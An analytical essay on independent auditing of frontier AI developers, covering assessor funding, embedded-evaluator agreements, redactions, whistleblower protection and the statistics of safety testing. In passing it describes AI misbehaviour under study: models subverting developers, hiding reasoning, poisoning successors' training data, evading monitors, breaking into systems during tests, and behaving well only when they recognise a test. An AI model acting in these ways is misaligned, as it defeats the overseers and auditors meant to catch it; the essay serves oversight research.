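Credit ratings provide some evidence that who pays an assessor can affect the assessment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Insurers have a better reason than developers to want an accurate assessment, but an insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million has no financial reason to ask whether an accident would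 cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Some insurers have also asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks. Koivula and Tlaie conclude that insurance would need strong liability laws to support it.

Governments already pay for some of this work. According to Brundage and colleagues, UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has much less. Publicly funded assessors don't depend on developers for money, but a government that wants its AI industry to succeed may not welcome a damning report.

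Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent work so far. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from one group of donors. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office and support from UK AISI. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual AI company employees, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers. METR has since tightened its rules and now refuses donations from any frontier AI company employee.

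Brundage and colleagues did not recommend a model, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. A compulsory pool seems the best option because it is closest to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, where the researchers also proposed charging the plants to sustain the pool. Philanthropy and government money can support research and investigations that no developer would choose to fund.

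### How much income can come from one client

Auditors in other fields often use a benchmark of 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees to judge whether it depends too heavily on one client. An assessor with six frontier developers paying equal fees, and no other income, would get 16.7% of its fees from each, which is over both benchmarks even though it works for most of the leading companies.

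With seven equal clients, the share falls to 14.3%. Ten clients would bring it to exactly 10%, and 11 would bring it to 9.1%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire the same assessor, so the alternative is to earn money elsewhere:

one client's share = fee from that client ÷ (fees from all frontier clients + other income)

If the six developers pay $1 million each, the assessor needs more than about $670,000 of other income to bring each developer's share of its total income below 15%, and more than $4 million to bring it below 10%. Unequal fees make this much harder. If one developer pays $2 million and the other five still pay $1 million each, that developer provides 28.6% of the fees, and the assessor would need more than $13 million from elsewhere to bring the developer's share of total income below 10%.

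The other income could come from testing AI for hospitals or banks, or from smaller AI companies. It should not come from consulting for the same developers, since that would increase the dependence it is meant to reduce. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold because it has so few companies. If the threshold is raised, the assessor should at least publish each client's share of its income.

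Meeting the benchmark also doesn't guarantee independence. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's assessment fees could be a tiny part of its income, but the conflict created by their other deal would remain. METR gets none of its fees from developers but still needs their permission to see unreleased models. A better test would cover everything of value that passes between the assessor and the developer, including free computing, and what the assessor would lose if the relationship ended.

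### Safeguards for the people and firms involved

Many of the people best qualified to assess a frontier developer used to work for one and still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they hold. Indirect holdings are harder to avoid, because an index fund may include AI companies or their investors. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

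A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. It stops auditors from judging decisions they helped make, or from being lenient toward a company they hope to join soon. But a long wait would exclude many of the few people with recent experience. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British systems assurance consultancy, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties. The lead would sign the findings, which would make it harder for them to act as a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest.

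Disclosure is easier to arrange. AEF-1, the first standard for frontier AI evaluations, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, SecureBio and five other organisations founded in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluation. Payment must not depend on the result, and evaluators must be free to choose their methods and must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. They also report who did the work, its scope, and any limits on access or publication.

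SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure revealed how little time it had with Astra. The standard did not prevent this, because adoption is voluntary and an evaluator that insists on more time may get none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies hold all the bargaining power and that laws should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Even without a law, if every credible evaluator insisted on the same minimum, developers would find it harder to look for a less demanding one.

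Accreditation would show a buyer or regulator that an assessor has certain skills and follows certain rules. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work. California is creating a public register of AI auditors with its own independence rules. But Gujarat's auditors had certificates too, so accreditation is of little use unless someone checks accredited assessors' work and can revoke their accreditation.

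Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors for serious violations and revoke their accreditation. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could pay staff more than a government agency can, but a government would approve its standards. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members, many of whom would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

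This body, like other outsiders, would have difficulty getting access. Developers would have to let another group see much of what the auditor saw, or its inspectors couldn't tell whether the auditor had missed something. Still, it is the safeguard most like Gujarat's re-checks, and without it the other safeguards depend largely on assessors policing themselves. Koivula and Tlaie would add a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

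### Whether there are enough assessors

Money for assessors is growing quickly. METR's *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. In 2024, METR received $13.6 million in contributions and spent $8.2 million, according to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was seeking about $5 million for each of three main lines of work. The new commitments may cover several years, so they can't be compared directly with the annual figures for 2024.

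Private investors are interested too. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. It raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation, and its revenue was eight times its total for 2025, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. This is good evidence of demand for independent testing, but a company that measures how well models do professional work may not be equipped to audit a developer's security or release decisions.

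Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the new funding. Barnes had earlier blamed part of the difficulty on the salaries AI companies offer. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees assessing frontier AI safety. Placing six assessors inside each of six developers would take 36 people, which is most of METR's full-time staff.

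Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now." Brundage and colleagues argue that no single organisation needs all the skills. A lead auditor could hire specialists as subcontractors, or several firms could form a consortium. For example, an accounting firm might review governance and records while penetration testers examine security and a nonprofit tests the models. They also want to train academics, including graduate students, to do some of the work, which they think could provide broad coverage at the lower assurance levels but not at the highest ones.

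Consortia could plausibly supply enough assessors for security and governance, where large firms already have thousands of suitable staff. They will help less with rare skills such as biosecurity, because forming a consortium doesn't increase the number of experts. Each member has its own clients and investments, so a consortium needs to disclose every member's ties. The lead auditor should take responsibility for the whole result, or each firm may assume that another one checked the difficult part.

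Legal risk could deter some assessors from the most important work. A developer might sue over a report that hurt its share price, and the cost of a legal defense could ruin a small nonprofit even if it won the case. Brundage and colleagues support limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. The protection has to be narrow, because auditors who could never be held liable would have less reason to be careful.

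## Setting the terms for embedded assessors and publication

A developer and its assessor have to agree on what the assessor can examine and what it can tell the public. These terms matter most for embedded assessors, who work inside the company and see much that they can't publish. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that access comparable to an employee's lets embedded assessors watch a model develop in training, follow the decisions about how the company builds and uses it, and question the staff involved.

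In the same September 2026 announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report. Each assessor has therefore had to negotiate its own terms with the developer, which has the stronger position because it can refuse to let anyone in.

### What the agreement has to settle

The developer and the assessor first have to agree on what the assessor will examine. Mowshowitz quotes the terms of OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These are good claims to audit because evidence could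 prove any of them false. But a fixed list may prevent Apollo from pursuing anything else it notices.

METR's agreement with OpenAI is looser in one way, because it lets METR set its own priorities and change course. At first, though, METR can do this only within the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. If a smaller run had taught a model to cheat, METR would probably miss it. A useful extra clause would let an assessor propose new questions and tell the public if the company refused them.

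What embedded assessors can find is limited by their number and their time. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 hours, close to the 1,000 that *Comprehension Audits* allowed for examining one subject at one company. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which would come to nearly four times as many hours as METR's study if they all work full time. Even so, Krell warns in Global Security Mag that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents, and that a team of six could spend most of its time keeping up with them.

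Companies may also want to restrict the assessors themselves. According to Reuters, the parties discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Barring one person from holding both jobs is sensible, but if the rule covered whole organisations, METR could not work with both Anthropic and OpenAI at once, and there are too few assessors to replace it. An observer in the room would protect documents but make interviews much less candid.

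The agreement should say what information the company can withhold and why. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can refuse Apollo information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce, since an unfavourable document will often contain intellectual property too. The assessor is better protected if it can report each important refusal and let readers judge the reason.

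The company may have several kinds of control over publication. A veto lets it stop the whole report, a right to redact lets it remove passages, and a right only to comment lets it ask for changes that the assessor can refuse. Reuters saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. This could amount to a veto if "confidential" covered most of what the evaluator learned.

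The assessor also needs permission to say that the company removed something from the report. If an assessor who has this permission reports no redactions, the reader knows the account is complete. Without it, even a report that says the assessor found no serious problem might be missing an important passage, and the reader couldn't tell.

### Six agreements from 2026

| Agreement | Size and scope | Access | Publication |
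|---|---|---|---|
| METR with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | One month; risks from AI agents used inside the companies | Best internal models with their full written reasoning; non-public information about use and monitoring | No company approved the joint report, but each could redact information about itself or withdraw silently |
| METR and Redwood Research with OpenAI, July to August | Two researchers for three weeks; internal monitoring | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Broad public summary only; OpenAI could redact, and the assessors could not independently disclose that |
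| METR with Anthropic, August to October | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks; speed of AI research | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose this and say whether its findings depended on it |
| METR embedded at Anthropic, from October | Six staff; risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can dispute this publicly |
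| SecureBio with Anthropic, announced in October | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo with OpenAI, announced in November | Six people for four months; four claims about subversion | Agreed models, code, data and training results; staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |

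METR describes its four-company pilot as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports for approval. In the pilot, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could use. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft of the joint report as a courtesy and made minor edits in response.

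The weak point was that any company that had not yet approved the use of its information could withdraw without the public knowing. Readers of the report therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left after a bad result. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR acknowledged that its decisions were affected by its need for good relations with the companies. It was reluctant to challenge redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These were probably reasonable concessions to get four rivals into a first trial. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It would be better if companies announced their participation before that work began, so that the public would know if one dropped out.

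The terms of OpenAI's summer trial were worse for the public. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary. The assessors found weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed them in its production safeguards, but the assessors have not verified this. Because the assessors could not independently disclose redactions, OpenAI would get no credit for leaving an important finding in. They expected more transparency in future work.

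A company can also hold a veto and not use it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their METR review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback, none to their conclusions. The review was quite critical, so the veto doesn't seem to have softened it much. But this shows only how Anthropic treated a review that eventually became public.

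### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's four assessors

In October, Anthropic replaced that arrangement with a three-tier system, which CNA describes in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Assessors in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The top tier adds access like an employee's, and METR is the only organisation in it.

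Anthropic compares the top tier to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the assessors' access but not their authority, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or decide which of them get more access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after the current review. This gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic during that review, even if nobody intends this.

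Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. New evaluators may well make mistakes, but Anthropic could correct these with a right to comment and a published reply, so it does not need the power to block a report.

OpenAI's four agreements cover different kinds of work. Apollo will look for subversion and METR will study misbehaviour in a large training run, and a further assessment of monitoring is planned. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training.

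OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and it does seem closer to consulting than to an audit. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may improve OpenAI's models a good deal, but counting Goodfire as an independent assessor overstates how much outside scrutiny OpenAI has accepted.

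### An assessment with most of its best evidence removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is the clearest example so far of what is lost through redaction. METR concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

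Part of the evidence is public. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of a broad index of AI capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, though these estimates came from informal polls and interviews.

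METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where the gaps are.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said they were made because the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and because publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

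The roadmap argument is plausible. If a new training technique had doubled a company's rate of progress, publishing it would work against slowing the industry down. But Anthropic had the same commercial interest in secrecy as any company, and an outsider cannot tell which redactions it would have made for safety alone. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it wanted evaluators to share their evidence as well as their conclusions.

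In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) explains why assessors should publish their evidence as well as their conclusions. Researchers do not yet have a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can issue a short opinion because other accountants know what work it involved. An opinion about a frontier model depends much more on the assessor's judgement, and other researchers can't improve the methods if they never see the evidence. The Anthropic assessment fits this description, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

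Brundage and colleagues suggest that some audits use a second assessor with the same access as the first. Such an assessor could have told readers whether the evidence supported METR's estimate without exposing Anthropic's methods, but would not have helped outside researchers develop better methods, which is Cotra's larger concern.

There is some precedent for checking redactions. When Anthropic published its own report on sabotage in 2025, METR (2025) read the full version and found that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. In November 2026 Anthropic redacted the assessor's report, not its own, and nobody independent of both organisations publicly reviewed the redactions.

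The assessor's freedom to state conclusions still had value. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day and under similar terms. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a conclusion Anthropic was presumably not eager to see published.

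McCandlish said the study of research speed had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The study's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, whereas the October terms limit redactions to narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. The October terms might have left more of the evidence unredacted, depending on how broadly Anthropic interprets those categories.

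### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September, after the break-in at Hugging Face drew attention to the risks of AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access," and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence."

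Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said it normally redacted confidential information.

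On 14 October METR proposed that developers should let assessors interview staff privately and publish promptly, and should be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced new terms for METR that largely meet Amodei's pledge, but the pledge is still unmet for SecureBio, which needs permission to publish. In September Anthropic had described Accenture's assessors as embedded while the two companies were still working out what the assessors could see and report.

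OpenAI delivered less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that all four assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The article also quotes a post by Tomek Korbak, one of the three employees OpenAI had fired, who called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

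Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, defended the programme, saying it gives the deep access to sensitive tools and models needed to assess the most important safety claims. OpenAI said embedded assessments had no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary document that several developers had signed.

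OpenAI's defence has some merit, because Apollo's access is deep. Apollo can query versions of a model saved during training and see the rewards that shaped it, which are much more useful for studying subversion than building access and a desk. But an employee can overhear that a colleague is worried about something else and ask about it. Apollo cannot do this freely, so "employee-like" is the wrong description. OpenAI should either use another term or widen the access.

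### Private conversations with staff

Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. Apollo can suggest others, but if an employee OpenAI hasn't chosen approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who wants to report a problem without their manager knowing is unlikely to accept OpenAI's involvement.

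Apollo also can't publish something it learned in a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for part of a training run. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish the engineer's statement, but it can tell the public that it asked for confirmation and did not get it, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

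The rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be wrong about things outside their own work, and a casual remark should not become a published finding without support. But the request for confirmation may identify the source. If only three people on the approved list knew about the monitor, OpenAI could guess who had talked. Apollo could make guessing harder by asking for confirmation of many statements at once, including some that came from documents.

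Better terms would let assessors interview any willing employee alone, without telling the company who had spoken. The terms could still require independent evidence for any factual claim the assessors publish, and let the company keep particular secrets out of the report. This would address most of OpenAI's legitimate concerns.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees have reason to think about these details because OpenAI fired Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the beginning of October 2026. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account.

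Korbak was the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He had argued inside OpenAI that METR might not get enough access, while a vice president wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was campaigning against model designs that would hide more of an AI's reasoning. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss this with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.

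On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI fired them a week later. Greenblatt denies that he was the source for the story, and all three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

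OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach beyond what the three described in their open letter. The company told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

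According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. For Wang, OpenAI instead cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, had opened one sensitive message by mistake and had reported it at once.

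Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations. Both could be partly true. The three may have broken a rule about how to communicate, and the company may have enforced it more strictly because it disliked what they were saying. Employment privacy is a fair reason for OpenAI to say little publicly, but the three have invited the company to set out its concerns to them in writing, which it could do privately.

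The effect on other staff matters even if OpenAI was entirely justified. In an open letter covered by Engadget in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three warned that the company's statements had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, but fear would be a natural reaction to watching the main contact for an outside investigation lose his job. Nolan (2026) concludes more broadly in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

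Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to say what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted answers by 13 November. The representatives also wrote that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the executives had replied that testing had to move fast. If that is right, internal warnings alone were not enough.

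Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how employees interact with auditors. An agreement could name the assessor's staff, provide an approved private channel, and list the few subjects that employees must not discuss. It could also bar discipline for honest statements made to the assessor through that channel. Such terms would have removed the argument over Signal and made it much easier to tell whether anyone had leaked a secret.

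### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from retaliating against some employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway.

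The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It would probably also exclude an employee who reported that a chatbot was encouraging self-harm, because the threshold for catastrophic risk is high.

The biggest gap for embedded assessment is that SB 53 does not mention private assessors among those who can receive a protected report. It protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. A safety researcher could therefore be protected for telling the attorney general about a danger but not for telling METR, whose staff might be working in the same office and would understand it much sooner.

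In Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover more people and more problems. It would protect current and former employees and contractors throughout the industry who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. An employee who faced retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and an employment contract could not waive these rights. But this bill, too, would protect only reports made to government or within the company, not reports to an independent assessor.

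A promise in the assessor's contract would only partly fill the gap, because the employee is not a party to that contract and might be unable to enforce it. The company would also need to put the same promise in its employment policies. Legislators could fill the gap more reliably by adding accredited assessors to the list of people who can receive a protected report. California could use its planned register of AI auditors to define who qualifies.

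## Testing the models and judging the evidence

Once the terms are agreed, the assessor should examine the developer's argument before running any tests. Otherwise, the assessor may spend weeks on a question that makes no difference to the conclusion.

### From the claim to a verdict

The assessor first restates the claim precisely enough to test. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of sabotage from Anthropic's models was very low. It considered nine routes to disaster, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and made three general claims about why the risk was lower on all of them. One was that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR suggested replacing "complex" with the length of task on which the model would fail to hide its reasoning, so that someone could check the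 claim.

Next, the assessor lists what has to be true for the claim to hold. Early in that review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR expected to rely on. Listing assumptions can also reveal one that the developer left out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found such an omission in Anthropic's argument about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The argument would be much weaker if another major AI developer used Claude on a large scale, because that developer might have worse safeguards. Anthropic had not listed this among the conditions for applying its conclusion to later models.

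The assessor then repeats some of the developer's tests, starting with those that would change the conclusion if they were wrong. One test of Opus 4.6 measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic found the published result concerning, but later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. This was reassuring about the model, but it made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments. Repeating a random sample of those experiments would have let METR estimate the error rate.

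A developer's tests cover the dangers the developer thought of, so the assessor needs some tests of its own. For its study of AI agents inside four companies in early 2026, METR (2026) used eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR and the research group Epoch AI also built MirrorCode, a test in which agents must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents can now complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks.

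Records show what happened outside the planned tests, provided that the search is good enough. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests to find the three break-ins by Claude that it disclosed in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident that the search missed. Staff found it in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside organization, when they came across another set in which Claude had internet access.

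Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs such as web addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding four known incidents is a fairly weak test, because a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. An assessor could test the search better by planting 60 fake incidents among the transcripts. If the search found all 60, the assessor could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 5% of similar incidents.

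It makes sense to read the records first and use them to choose questions for staff interviews. METR's questions in 2025 included whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report or the documents behind it. Interviews are good for finding leads but much worse for measurement. Anthropic's main evidence for the upper limit of Opus 4.6's autonomous abilities was a small survey of its employees, and METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch a worrying new ability.

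By this stage, the assessor will have been unable to check some things and must decide how much each one matters. METR counts "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its sources. In March it said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable, but no such evidence exists for a model that only its developer uses.

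Evaluators should state the limits of their conclusions so that readers know which parts to rely on. METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is an example. According to Chan and Huamani, METR warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier work. The recent gain would also look too big if Anthropic had understated its earlier progress. But METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the cause.

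### What 1,000 clean tests can rule out

Suppose an assessor sends a model 1,000 requests that it should refuse, and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1,000. The assessor can work out the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003

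The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows around 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate might be zero, but this test can't show it. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials without a failure, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million such trials.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the assessor notices every failure, that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, and that the test requests are a random sample of real ones. These invented examples show how much the limit can change when an assumption is wrong:

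| What happens in the 1,000 clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Every assumption holds | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| The grader notices only 60% of failures | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| The model recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| The assessor sent 50 requests 20 times each, and the model always treats the same request in the same way | 5.8% | 58,000 |

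Real requests also differ from test requests in ways that no formula can correct. Attackers reword a refused request until something works and then share the wording, so a prompt that nobody used last month could cause thousands of failures this month. Any later change to the system would also make the measured failure rate out of date.

AI agents make the problem worse because one job can involve hundreds of actions. If each action had an independent 0.3% chance of going wrong, something would go wrong in about 45% of jobs with 200 actions.

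When a failure could be catastrophic, one failure in a million uses would be far too many, and nobody could run enough realistic tests to rule out that failure rate. Developers therefore also need other arguments, such as evidence that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm.

### Ways a test can mislead

Showing that a model lacks an ability requires good elicitation, which means drawing out its best performance. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. METR thought the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with very expensive help, such as a program that ran it 1,000 times and took the most common answer. METR did not think this made Opus 4 dangerous, because the method was impractical and hour-long tasks were still far too easy to matter. Still, a model's measured limit depends partly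 on the tester's budget.

Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes a test of whether the model could time rare harmful actions well. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was "under-elicited" on this test, which undermined the company's confidence in the result, and it had no alternative test.

A model may also have been trained on the test or something very similar. For a test of knowledge, the assessor can write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score falls. Tests of good behaviour are harder to protect, because developers deliberately train models to behave well in similar situations. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training simply taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks, the standard tests of whether a model has the aims its developer intended.

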